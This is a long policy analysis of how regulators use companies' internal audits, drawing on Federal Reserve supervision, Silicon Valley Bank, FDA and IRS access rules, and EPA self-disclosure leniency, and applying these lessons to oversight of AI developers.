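The older letter, SR 03-5, includes a 2003 policy that four federal agencies issued jointly. Under the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Interagency Policy Statement*, examiners should have full and timely access to the internal auditors and their working papers, risk assessments, plans, reports and budgets. If a bank delays access, examiners may widen the examination. If internal audit is inadequate, examiners consider changing the scope of their work and raise their concerns with the head of internal audit. They can then take those concerns to the board and, for material weaknesses, seek enforcement action.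 Their conclusions should also affect the bank's ratings.

The second letter, SR 13-1 (2013), applies to institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. Under the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, examiners rate internal audit as either effective or ineffective. A function can be effective despite minor faults, such as incomplete documentation, but not if they affect a critical part of its work. Examiners don't rely on an ineffective function at all.

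The criteria resemble those financial auditors use but are more detailed. For example, the audit committee should approve the pay of the head of internal audit, and staff who move into internal audit from elsewhere in the bank should wait a year before auditing their old activities. Internal audit should check high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months.

Examiners who rate a bank's internal audit function effective are allowed, but not required, to rely on its work. They may reduce or drop their own tests if internal audit has recently covered the same area, but in high-risk areas they have to consider whether they need to do more work themselves. At least once a year, they should review the audit committee's independence and the internal audit function's quality, methods, plans and working papers. The Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and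 Its Outsourcing* (2013) is still in force, and an October 2025 revision only removed references to reputational risk.

### The 2025 change

When examiners find a problem that a bank must correct, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank makes changes, its internal auditors test them, and the examiners decide whether to close the finding.

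Examiners could already use internal audit's tests at this stage if they considered the function effective. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) made this the normal approach. The acting heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division wrote the memo, which is dated 29 October 2025.

They told examiners not to perform "their own duplicative validations" of whether a bank had fully fixed a problem, unless the bank's internal audit had an unsatisfactory rating. If the rating was satisfactory, examiners should rely on internal audit. The rule covers both kinds of finding, as well as requirements in enforcement actions. Once a problem is fixed, examiners should close the finding rather than keep it open to see whether the fix lasts. They should then monitor the bank and hold it accountable if the problem returns.

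Suppose examiners find that a bank's treasury staff can change the assumptions in its interest-rate model without approval. The bank then requires a second team to approve every change. Its internal auditors test the next 20 changes and find an approval for each. Before October 2025, an examiner could have repeated some of these tests, or waited six months to see whether staff still got approval when they were busy. Under the new principles, the examiner was supposed to accept internal audit's result and close the finding.

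The Federal Reserve (2025) published the memo on 18 November and presented it as a way to focus on material financial risks, reduce duplication and simplify the process for correcting problems.

### Objections to the change

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously led supervision, criticized the change the same day in a speech, *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025). He argued that banks would in effect decide for themselves when to lift a finding, and that internal audit would "essentially displace validation by Federal Reserve examiners". He added that the Federal Reserve would not apply the approach to consumer protection rules.

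Barr cited the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as a precedent. The agency let the companies' internal auditors validate fixes, and its own staff sometimes closed findings without checking independently. Its inspector general criticised this in 2018 because examiners could do it "without a predicate supervisory conclusion", which presumably means without first judging that internal audit was good enough to trust. If so, the precedent is weaker than Barr suggests, because the Federal Reserve does require a satisfactory rating first.

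His point about staff seems stronger. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its Washington supervision division by 30% by the end of 2026. A smaller staff has more reason to use internal audit but less capacity to check whether it is reliable.

Supporters of the change can point to delays under the old system. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up on Safety and Soundness Findings* (July 2026) examined 15 findings at 13 large banks. Six came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same topic at several banks. Staff took several months to close five of these after the bank submitted its evidence. During that time, the finding stayed open even if the bank had fixed the problem, and a bank whose fix was inadequate might not find out.

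But the delays happened mainly because staff often left the decision until the next annual horizontal review and several groups had to agree on it. The Federal Reserve could have fixed those problems without giving up its own tests. The sample is also small, and the inspectors chose it by judgement, so it doesn't show how common the delays were.

### What changed in 2026?

The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), issued in April 2026, told examiners to "assess internal audit's validation and, if satisfactory, rely on" it. This partly answers Barr, because examiners now have to judge the particular piece of work as well as the audit function's general rating.

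| | 2013 guidance | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If internal audit is satisfactory | Examiners may use its work | Examiners should rely on its validation of a fix | Examiners should assess the validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory |
| When examiners do their own tests | At their discretion, especially in high-risk areas | Only if internal audit has an unsatisfactory rating | Only if internal audit is ineffective or missing, or has not validated the fix |
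| Whether the fix lasts | Internal audit should test this over time | Examiners monitor it after closing the finding | Examiners should not test it, but should issue a new finding or take stronger action if the fix fails |

According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, a bank's internal auditors send examiners a package of evidence, and the examiners check whether its scope was complete and the work was good. Examiners generally don't run their own tests if the internal audit function is effective.

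In the interest-rate example, an examiner who reads the package can ask where the list of 20 changes came from. If the internal auditors took it from the approval system, it would omit any change that nobody had submitted for approval. The examiner could reject the work for that reason without repeating any tests. But the package might not show that the second team approves every request within a minute without reading it. To discover that, someone would have to watch the team or question it about particular changes.

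As a result, bank examiners now do less retesting than the IAASB requires of a financial auditor. The Federal Reserve can reasonably reply that its examiners will return to the bank, whereas a financial auditor has to sign an opinion by a deadline. Return visits work for problems that grow slowly, but punishing a bank after a fix fails does little good if the bank has already collapsed because of it.

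SR 13-1 still expects internal auditors to test whether a fix lasts before they close an issue, which makes the ban on examiners doing so less drastic. However, it isn't clear whether an examiner may reject a validation because the internal auditors tested the new rule for only two weeks. Guynn and Williams want examiners to close findings as promptly as possible once the bank has fully fixed the problem, but a strict examiner could argue that two weeks of testing can't show the fix is complete.

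Such an examiner would be taking a risk, because the updated principles encourage banks to report examiners who don't follow them. The principles also raise the threshold for issuing findings. A safety problem must have caused significant harm to the bank's finances or create a significant probability of it. If the bank finds the problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, examiners will normally make only a nonbinding observation. *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the principles favour the banks on balance.

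### How old is the rating?

The Federal Reserve now relies more on banks' internal audit functions, and this works only if their ratings are accurate. An official told the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General that examiners review the effectiveness of these functions roughly once every three years. Because of the increased reliance, the office advised the Federal Reserve to consider more frequent assessments.

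Suppose a bank closes 10 findings a year, and its internal audit function deteriorates at a random point between two reviews. If reviews are three years apart, the next one comes 18 months later on average, and by then the bank would have closed about 15 findings based on a weak function's assurance. With yearly reviews, the average wait is six months and the number falls to about five. The annual check under SR 13-1 might detect the decline sooner, particularly if the head of internal audit or much of the staff has left. It is less likely to detect a decline in a team that keeps its people and manuals but gradually stops asking difficult questions.

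### Two other designs

British regulators can order a new review instead of using their own staff or the bank's internal auditors. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority require a report from a "skilled person", often an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can approve a reviewer the bank proposes or appoint one itself, and the bank pays in both cases.

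A British regulator with doubts about the interest-rate model could order a skilled person to test the approvals and search for changes that bypassed them. This would give the regulator new evidence without using many of its own staff. But the reviewer may hope to win other work from the bank, so the regulator has a reason to make the appointment itself. The regulator must suspect a problem before it can ask the right question, so these reviews can't replace routine supervision.

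Switzerland uses private auditors for the routine work too. In addition to having its accounts audited, a Swiss bank hires an audit firm to check that it complies with supervisory rules. The firm reports the results to the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). The Swiss describe these firms as an extended arm of the supervisor. This arrangement comes close to the substitution the Basel Committee advises against, although the committee accepts that supervisors in some countries give external auditors extra assignments.

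The main criticism is that the bank chooses and pays the firm that checks it on the supervisor's behalf. The International Monetary Fund raised this problem well before Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over. The collapse strengthened calls for FINMA to appoint the auditors directly and to carry out more inspections with its own staff.

Credit Suisse, however, is weak evidence that the auditors were the problem. In its account of the crisis, FINMA reported that it carried out more than 100 on-site reviews at the bank from 2018 to 2022 and found hundreds of matters that needed action. It later asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks. More independent auditors might have found more problems, but the bank was already failing to fix the ones FINMA had found.

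### What did examiners miss at Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. Barr led the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had rated its governance as satisfactory every year from 2017, while it was growing rapidly, until May 2022, when they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit function. An examiner who applied the 2025 principles in early 2022 might therefore have had to accept the internal auditors' validations a few months before other examiners criticised the internal audit function.

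The bank also shows how managers can make a risk look smaller without reducing it. In 2022 its model showed that rising interest rates would reduce its economic value (the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities) by more than its limits allowed. The bank then changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which brought the measured risk within the limits. To see the problem, an internal auditor would have had to check whether the new assumptions were true, not just whether the result was within the limits.

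The external auditor, KPMG, gave no warning either. It signed a clean opinion on the accounts about two weeks before the bank failed. The accounts disclosed large unrealised losses on the bank's bonds, but the opinion did not assess whether depositors would panic.

But examiners had found many of the weaknesses themselves, so relying too much on auditors was not the main failure. The review criticised examiners for acting too slowly and without enough force. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General says that the congressional hearings in May 2023 focused on the number of open findings and whether the bank had dealt with them in time.

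That number may be a less useful warning in future. In early 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all its open findings to decide which examiners could close, downgrade to observations or drop under the new principles. A bank's total could fall because it has fixed its problems, because its internal auditors wrongly believe it has, or because the threshold for a finding has risen. Anyone comparing totals from before and after the change will need to know why they differ.

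### The powers behind reliance

Supervisors can use internal audit with some confidence because they have ways to find out when it stops working. For example, an examiner can read the working papers as well as the summary, though internal auditors who expect this may write more cautiously.

Supervisors can also learn from the departure of a bank's head of internal audit. The Basel Committee wants banks to report it promptly and give the reasons, and says the supervisor should consider meeting the person to discuss them. A chief executive who removes an awkward auditor then risks having the auditor explain the dispute to the supervisor.

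The Basel Committee wants supervisors to require external auditors to report serious matters, such as a material breach of the law or a conflict within the board, directly to the supervisor instead of leaving this to the bank. The external auditor should also notify the supervisor if it resigns or the bank dismisses it. Many professional duties of confidentiality would otherwise discourage such reports, so the committee encourages countries to protect auditors who make them in good faith.

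Finally, if a bank's internal audit function is weak, the supervisor can widen its examination, lower the bank's ratings and take enforcement action until the board fixes the problem. The board therefore has a reason to protect its internal auditors even when their findings are unwelcome. An AI developer's board mostly lacks this reason where a government AI institute can test models only with the developer's agreement.

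## Do internal auditors write less candidly when regulators can read their reports?

Some probably do, but there is little evidence of how much. Bank examiners routinely read internal audit reports. Other American regulators have promised not to ask for similar documents, because they worry that people who expect an outside reader will write less frankly. Companies, judges and agencies have argued about this "chilling effect", as lawyers call it, for more than 50 years, mostly without data.

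### How could access make the reports worse?

Suppose an AI developer's internal auditors discover that a filter meant to block questions about biological weapons fails in long conversations, and that the product team has known this for two months. If they write that in their report, the board can order a fix. But a regulator could use the same sentence to justify a fine, and an injured person's lawyer could use it to prove that managers knew about the danger.

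The auditors work for the company, so they have a reason not to write a candid report that regulators can read. They might write that "opportunities exist to strengthen filter coverage", from which the board would learn very little. They might ask the company's lawyers to run the review, hoping that legal privilege will keep the result confidential. Or they might leave long conversations out of next year's audit plan, so that the audit produces no finding about them.

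Involving lawyers can keep investigation findings confidential. Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit Protects Internal Investigation Materials from Disclosure in Civil Suit* (2025) reports that an American appeals court threw out an order requiring the energy company FirstEnergy to hand over material from two internal investigations. But lawyers usually restrict who can see privileged papers, so the engineers who have to repair the filter might never read the full finding.

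### What can a regulator learn without the findings?

A regulator who can't see any findings can't tell a good internal audit function from a superficial one. Both can report that they finished 40 audits on time and that managers closed every issue, even if the good one's issues included the broken filter and the other's were all missing signatures on policy documents.

A regulator who reads the findings can also press managers to act on them. Suppose a company's internal auditors write down 80 serious flaws, and managers fix 60% of them, or 48, when no outsider can read the findings. If managers would fix 90% when a regulator can read them, access leads to more fixes unless the auditors leave out about 27 or more of the 80 flaws. With 27 left out, managers would fix 90% of the remaining 53, which is again about 48.

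At a company whose managers already fix 85% of the findings (68 flaws), the auditors would have to leave out only five. So a chilling effect does the most damage at well-run companies, and a regulator can't easily tell which companies are well run without seeing some findings.

### Five legal designs

American law has several compromises between secrecy and full access:

| Design | Who may see the document | For what use | Main exceptions |
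|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policy on quality audits | The company; inspectors may ask for a written certification | Confirming that audits and corrections took place | Some for-cause inspections, litigation and warrants; new rules for medical devices |
| Tax authority's restraint | The company and its accountants; tax examiners in unusual circumstances | Facts that examiners can't get elsewhere | Routine requests about certain tax-avoidance transactions |
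| Selective waiver for banks | Bank supervisors, even if the document is privileged | Supervision | None needed for other readers, against whom the privilege survives |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, which removes names before sharing reports | Learning from mistakes | Accidents and crimes |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | The hospital and a patient safety organisation | Improving care | Ordinary medical records; some criminal cases |

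The US Food and Drug Administration (2007) tells inspectors not to review or copy the results of a company's internal quality audits during routine inspections, with the stated aim of encouraging "candid and meaningful" audits. Inspectors may instead ask the company to certify in writing that it did the audits and made any necessary corrections. They can still read the reports during for-cause inspections of the sponsors and monitors of clinical trials, in litigation, or with a suitable warrant. They also keep access to required records about product failures and manufacturing errors, so a company can't hide a failed batch from inspectors by mentioning it in an audit.

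FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* allows drug makers to discard a routine audit report once they have verified the corrections, provided they keep the records of corrective action. An inspector can then see, for example, that the company changed a mixing time, but may never learn how bad the auditors thought the original problem was.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, shows similar restraint over tax accrual workpapers, in which a company or its accountants estimate how much extra tax the company might owe if the IRS challenged its tax positions. The Supreme Court recognised the IRS's right to obtain these papers in 1984, but in *Requesting Audit, Tax Accrual or Tax Reconciliation Workpapers* (2024), the IRS still tells examiners not to request them as standard procedure. An examiner must first identify a specific issue,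 seek the facts from the company and third parties, ask for further analysis, and reconcile the company's accounts with its tax return on that issue. A senior official must then approve the request.

The restraint is weaker for "listed transactions", which the IRS has identified as tax avoidance. If the company properly disclosed one, examiners routinely request only the workpapers about that transaction; otherwise, they request all the tax accrual workpapers for the year. This gives companies a reason to disclose, because failing to disclose one transaction can expose their private estimates about the others.

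### Can one regulator see a document without everyone else seeing it?

A company normally loses legal privilege over a document by showing it to an outsider. Under an exception called selective waiver, the company can show the document to one reader and keep the privilege against others. Congress gave banks this protection in 2006 for documents they submit to their supervisors. In *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted an equivalent rule for the companies it supervises, to encourage "the free flow of information". The bureau also claimed the power to demand privileged documents, but some of the companies disputed this.

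Elsewhere, most American courts reject selective waiver. K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals court decision that disclosing privileged communications to the government waives the privilege against everyone. A company may waive the privilege even if it had a duty to disclose. In a case described in Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had given papers to a Defense Department audit agency. The court considered the disclosure voluntary because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor.

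Selective waiver also doesn't make an ordinary internal audit report privileged, and it doesn't by itself stop the supervisor from acting on what it reads.

### Protected reports in aviation and hospitals

Aviation regulators chose to separate the agency that receives safety reports from the one that enforces the rules. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty too, even if the FAA learns about the violation another way.

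The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and studies reports of medical errors. Patients who sue, and most public authorities, can't obtain these analyses. The protection doesn't cover the original medical records, or records that the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. In a criminal case, a judge can inspect an analysis privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. An injured patient can use the medical records to prove which drug a nurse gave, but not the hospital's protected analysis of why the nurse gave it.

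Both schemes mainly collect reports about particular events. An internal auditor's report on a whole department contains more opinion about managers, and in most industries it has no comparable protection.

### The self-critical analysis privilege

American companies have also asked judges to protect internal reviews that no statute covers. The first to succeed was a hospital in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). After a patient died, his estate sued and asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his treatment. The court refused. According to Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, the court held that doctors can't criticise each other constructively "in an atmosphere of apprehension" that their words will end up in a malpractice suit.

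Some courts later extended this self-critical analysis privilege to other subjects, such as equal employment and railway accidents. A company that claims it generally has to show that:

- the document came from its own critical self-analysis;
- the public has a strong interest in the free flow of such information;
- disclosure would reduce that flow;
- the company expected to keep the document confidential and has done so.

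In *Reichhold Chemicals, Inc. v. Textron, Inc.* (1994), a dispute over industrial pollution, a judge in the Northern District of Florida accepted the privilege. He reasoned that without it, a company must choose between investigating thoroughly, which creates evidence against itself, and avoiding a record, which might leave the public in danger. But he protected only analyses of past events, and opponents could still obtain them by showing a special need. After reading the 13 disputed documents, he protected six.

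The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). A ship's first mate who hurt his back in a fall said he had slipped on oil from a leaking fitting, and he sought the minutes of the ship's safety committee from before the accident. The court ordered the company to produce them because companies have strong reasons to carry out routine safety reviews even if the reviews might be disclosed, including protecting their reputation and avoiding lawsuits. The minutes could also show whether the company knew about the leak and what it did about it. The court thought disclosure was more likely to stifle investigations carried out after an accident than routine reviews.

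An internal audit of a working safety filter looks more like the ship's minutes than an accident investigation, so its author would probably have little protection under either decision.

Courts have since become less willing to recognise the privilege. Foley & Lardner's *Different Standards for Self-Critical Analysis Privilege* (2015) reports that the Illinois Supreme Court refused to recognise it, and that courts in Indiana and Rhode Island had also refused in the absence of legislation. In *Lund v. City of Rockford* (2017), a judge in the Northern District of Illinois called it "moribund" since a 1990 US Supreme Court decision that denied universities a similar privilege. Even where the privilege exists, it may not protect documents from a regulator. A federal appeals court held in 1980 that it did not apply when a government agency sought the documents.

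### Is there direct evidence of chilling?

The court in *Dowling* pointed out that carmakers kept testing for safety after a jury awarded enormous punitive damages against Ford, partly because of an internal memo. This is some evidence that companies don't stop looking for safety problems, but it doesn't show that their engineers still write as frankly. The judge in *Reichhold* predicted that disclosure would reduce candour, but he had no measurements of it either.

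A recent rule change may provide better evidence. In February 2024, the FDA (2024) decided to drop the exemption for medical device makers' internal audits, starting in February 2026. Several companies objected that their reports might become less complete or useful. The agency answered that other countries' regulators could already read such reports, that the companies had them readily available, and that its inspectors could already see the resulting corrective actions. These are good reasons to think access would add little burden, but they don't show whether the reports would change.

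Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) advised manufacturers that they might need to review their internal audit processes. The old policy caused some confusion because the FDA's website still listed it as current the day after the new rule took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026).

By May 2026 the FDA had done just over 100 inspections under the new rule. At a conference panel covered in *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026), an FDA official said that inspectors need a reason to open the files, such as violations in how the company manages risk. A Johnson & Johnson lawyer said the company had trained its staff about the change and was being "more careful" with the language in its audits, to present the context accurately. That could mean more precise reports or more guarded ones. Another lawyer on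 the panel thought it was too early to know.

Stronger evidence comes from tax. In 2010, the IRS began requiring some corporations to list their uncertain tax positions on a new form, Schedule UTP. The form mostly covers positions for which a company has recorded a reserve in its accounts. The IRS (2010) widened its policy of restraint at the same time, presumably to reassure companies. In a 2017 paper, the accounting researcher Erin Towery found from confidential tax returns that companies recorded smaller reserves for uncertain positions after the change but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently changed what they wrote about the risk without reducing it.

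The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers from punishment when they reported their own mistakes and kept their reports confidential. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone. Controllers also have more to fear from reporting than internal auditors do, because auditors mostly write about other people's mistakes.

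Together, the tax and aviation results make it likely that people change what they write down when an outsider with the power to punish can read it. They don't show how large the effect would be for internal audit.

Researchers could use the FDA's change to test whether regulators' access makes internal auditors less candid. Many device makers already belonged to an international programme whose outside auditors could read their internal audit reports. If access reduces candour, it should have done so after February 2026 mainly at companies outside the programme. Researchers could measure candour by the share of the problems found by FDA inspectors that internal audit had already recorded. Counting internal audit findings wouldn't be enough, because the number might also fall when a company improves its factory. The inspectors would have to find the problems before reading the internal audit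 reports, because otherwise they might copy them from the reports.

### How much should an AI evaluator see?

An AI developer that wants to share privileged papers is in a worse position than a bank. The bank statute covers submissions to banking supervisors, not to an AI institute. CAISI works largely through agreements with developers, so an American court might well treat a submission to it as voluntary, as in the MIT case. People suing the developer could then ask for the same papers.

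Moving findings to in-house lawyers may not do much to keep those findings from regulators in Europe. The EU's highest court held in 2010 that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers have no legal privilege in the European Commission's competition investigations. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a developer's lawyers would have to consider whether the same rule applies to it.

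But most internal audit reports aren't privileged to begin with, and people who sue the developer can ask for them directly. Keeping a report from the regulator therefore protects the company less than its managers may hope. A regulator could reasonably choose among four kinds of access:

| Access | What the evaluator would learn about the broken filter | Likely effect on the authors |
|---|---|---|
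| Full access, with copies | The finding, the tests behind it and the managers' response | Strongest pressure to soften, since copies may reach other agencies or a court |
| Access on the developer's premises | The same, but without copies to take away | Somewhat less pressure, because fewer people will read the report |
| Ratings only | That internal audit rated the filter "needs improvement" | Little pressure on the wording, but some on the rating |
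| Serious unresolved findings only | The finding, if it is still open and the auditors graded it as serious | Pressure to lower the grade or close the finding early |

Full access to internal audit reports gives the evaluator the most evidence, but a developer that deals with five regulators would have to send five copies of a document explaining how to get around its filter. Sharing only the audit ratings avoids this, but the evaluator then can't tell whether the audit function does any real auditing. The written certifications that the FDA accepts have much the same limitation.

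The evaluator would save time if it could see only serious unresolved findings. However, it would miss the filter failure if the auditors graded it "moderate" or managers declared it fixed a day before the reporting deadline. The evaluator would need to check a sample of the lower-graded and closed findings to notice this.

The best default is probably to let the evaluator read any internal audit report and its working papers on the developer's premises. The developer could also be required to notify the evaluator of any serious finding still open after, say, 60 days. Showing the evaluator a privileged paper might waive the privilege even if the evaluator takes no copy, so this arrangement would work best for ordinary audit reports.

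The evaluator's powers matter as well as its access. The UK's AISI can't fine a developer, so it could act rather like NASA and agree not to pass internal auditors' opinions to enforcement agencies. The agreement would need exceptions for crimes and immediate dangers. If AISI learned that a model customers were using had a broken bioweapons filter, it could hardly withhold that information.

The AI Office can't promise the same separation, because it both examines developers and enforces the law. It could instead follow American patient safety law, which distinguishes records from later analysis. The filter's logs and test results could be used as evidence, even if the internal auditors had attached them to a report, but the auditors' opinions about who was to blame could not. The AI Office could still fine the developer for the broken filter, but would have to prove the failure from the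 logs.

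## Does leniency for self-reported violations lead companies to audit themselves?

A regulator that wants companies to look for their own violations can promise smaller penalties for the ones they report. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this since 1995 under its Audit Policy. Thousands of companies have reported violations under the policy, but most of what they report seems to be minor. It is harder to establish whether companies also audit themselves more, because the EPA's figures don't include companies that audit and find nothing, or that find something and don't report it.

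### The EPA's terms

The EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. The gravity-based part depends on how serious the violation was. The other part recovers the economic benefit the company gained by not complying, such as a year's interest on the price of a filter it should have bought last year.

The EPA waives the whole gravity-based part if a company meets nine conditions:

- An environmental audit or a compliance management system found the violation.
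- The law did not already require the monitoring, sampling or auditing that found it.
- The company tells the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law says so.
- It does so before a regulator would probably have found the violation through its own investigation or a tip.
- It corrects the violation, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
- It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
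- The same or a closely related violation has not happened at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
- The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create a possible imminent and substantial danger, or break the terms of an order or consent agreement.
- The company cooperates.

A company that meets every condition except the first, for example because an employee noticed the violation by chance, gets a 75% reduction. In both cases the EPA may still collect the economic benefit the company gained from the violation. The EPA won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the relevant conditions. It doesn't routinely ask for audit reports.

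The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe there may be a violation. If an engineer noticed a problem more than 21 days before an internal auditor found it, it may therefore be too late to report it in time.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. Companies now submit most disclosures through an online system that the EPA built to process routine cases automatically. National Law Review reports that the agency's inspector general has recommended national guidance for screening these disclosures, along with staff training and performance measures. Without good screening, the system could process a disclosure containing evidence of a crime as a routine case.

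The EPA's website still presented the policy as current in June 2026. In August 2025, Kelley Drye's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* said the agency preferred voluntary disclosure and help with compliance to adversarial enforcement. Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* urges companies in Tennessee to make disclosures while this attitude lasts. Kelley Drye and Butler Snow are law firms and might expect to be paid for helping companies with disclosures.

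### When is it cheaper to confess?

Suppose a factory has gained $20,000 by breaking a rule. The gravity-based penalty would be $100,000, and there is a 10% chance that the EPA will discover the violation on its own.

Cost of silence: 0.10 × ($100,000 + $20,000) = $12,000

Cost of disclosure: $0 + $20,000 = $20,000

A company that only wants to minimise its expected penalty will keep quiet unless the chance of detection, p, is above one in six. Above that point, the expected penalty for keeping quiet, $120,000 × p, is more than the $20,000 it would pay if it disclosed. If the company qualifies only for the 75% reduction, it would pay $25,000 + $20,000 = $45,000 if it disclosed, so the chance of detection would have to be above 37.5%.

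One in six is also the threshold below which breaking the rule on purpose is profitable, because the expected penalty is then smaller than the $20,000 gain. The EPA could attract more confessions by letting companies keep the gain, but companies could then break rules deliberately, profit for a while, and confess without losing anything.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. If the 10% is a yearly chance and the violation continues, the chance of detection over two years is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is enough to make disclosure cheaper. Fear of prosecution and the hope of friendlier inspectors also favour disclosure. But a company that discloses must pay within weeks for a repair it might otherwise never pay for, and neighbours might use the disclosure to sue.

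The biggest omission is the decision whether to audit. An audit leaves documents and witnesses, so suppose it raises the chance of detection from 10% to 25%. A company that has done the audit now expects to pay $30,000 if it stays silent and $20,000 if it discloses, so it discloses. But a company that never audited expects to pay only $12,000, and it saves the cost of the audit. A manager who suspects a violation and foresees this would cancel the audit. Leniency can therefore lead companies to report violations they already know about without leading them to look for others.

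### How penalties can discourage looking

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of self-reporting. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who turn themselves in, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. In the factory example, a regulator could charge $11,900 for a disclosed violation. The company would prefer this to an expected penalty of $12,000, and the threat of penalties would deter violations almost as well as before.

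But this assumes that companies already know about their violations. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies the case where companies have to investigate first. Occidental Petroleum, for instance, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four Texas facilities.

Their main example is the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado. During a costly review of its operations, Coors found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the emissions, which the state would never have known about otherwise, and the state then used that disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

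Here is a simplified version of Pfaff and Sanchirico's argument. A factory's managers know that something is leaking but not where. The leak will do $100,000 of harm. An audit to find it costs $10,000 and the repair costs $60,000, so preventing the harm is worth the total cost of $70,000. The regulator has a 20% chance of catching the leak if the company has done the audit and 10% if it hasn't.

The regulator sets the fine at $500,000 so that a company that has found the leak expects to pay 20% × $500,000 = $100,000, the full harm. If the company never looks, it expects to pay only 10% × $500,000 = $50,000. The audit and repair would cost $70,000, so it doesn't look. With these chances of detection, the company will investigate only if the audit and repair together cost less than half the harm.

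A second problem arises when a repair isn't worthwhile. If the repair cost $150,000, leaving the leak alone would be cheapest for everyone. An audit would then double the company's expected fine from $50,000 to $100,000 and do nothing for the environment.

In principle, the regulator could solve both problems by fining the company $1 million if it hadn't investigated and $500,000 if it had. The expected fine would be $100,000 either way, so the company would have no reason to stay ignorant. But regulators can't easily tell a serious investigation from a superficial one, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three signals that a regulator can observe.

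First, the regulator could reward disclosure by fining a company $100,000 for a leak it discloses and $1 million for one the regulator finds itself. The lower fine would require a verified account of the leak, which a company can't give unless it has found the leak. A company that has found one through an audit would rather pay $60,000 to repair it than disclose it and pay $100,000, or stay silent and face an expected fine of $200,000.

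The second signal is how the regulator found the violation. In the paper's example, the chance of detection is 30% after an investigation and 15% without one. Revealing documents turn up in 70% of cases where a company has investigated and in 20% of cases where it hasn't. The regulator charges eight times the harm if it finds no such document, and much less if it does. The text puts this lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the sums only work with one and a third. The expected fine then equals the harm for both kinds of company:

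With an investigation: 0.21 × 4/3 + 0.09 × 8 = 1

Without: 0.03 × 4/3 + 0.12 × 8 = 1

Fining a company less when the regulator finds a damaging internal report is the opposite of what most prosecutors would do. It might reduce the pressure on internal auditors to write vaguely, but some companies would probably file superficial reports just to qualify for the lower fine.

The third proposal adds a fine for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known. This punishes ignorance directly, but the regulator has to know what the repair would have cost.

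Pfaff and Sanchirico give reasons to be careful with disclosure in particular. A company might report its smaller violations and withhold the serious ones, hoping the regulator will then leave it alone. Disclosure could also save less than it appears to, because the regulator must still be ready to catch companies that don't report, including those that sensibly decided an audit wasn't worth the cost.

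### What do companies report?

Companies are most likely to report their own violations when they fear that a regulator will catch them, according to the few studies reviewed in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007). One of these studies, published by the same researchers in 2008, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or singled them out for closer scrutiny. However, other researchers have found no such effect from inspections.

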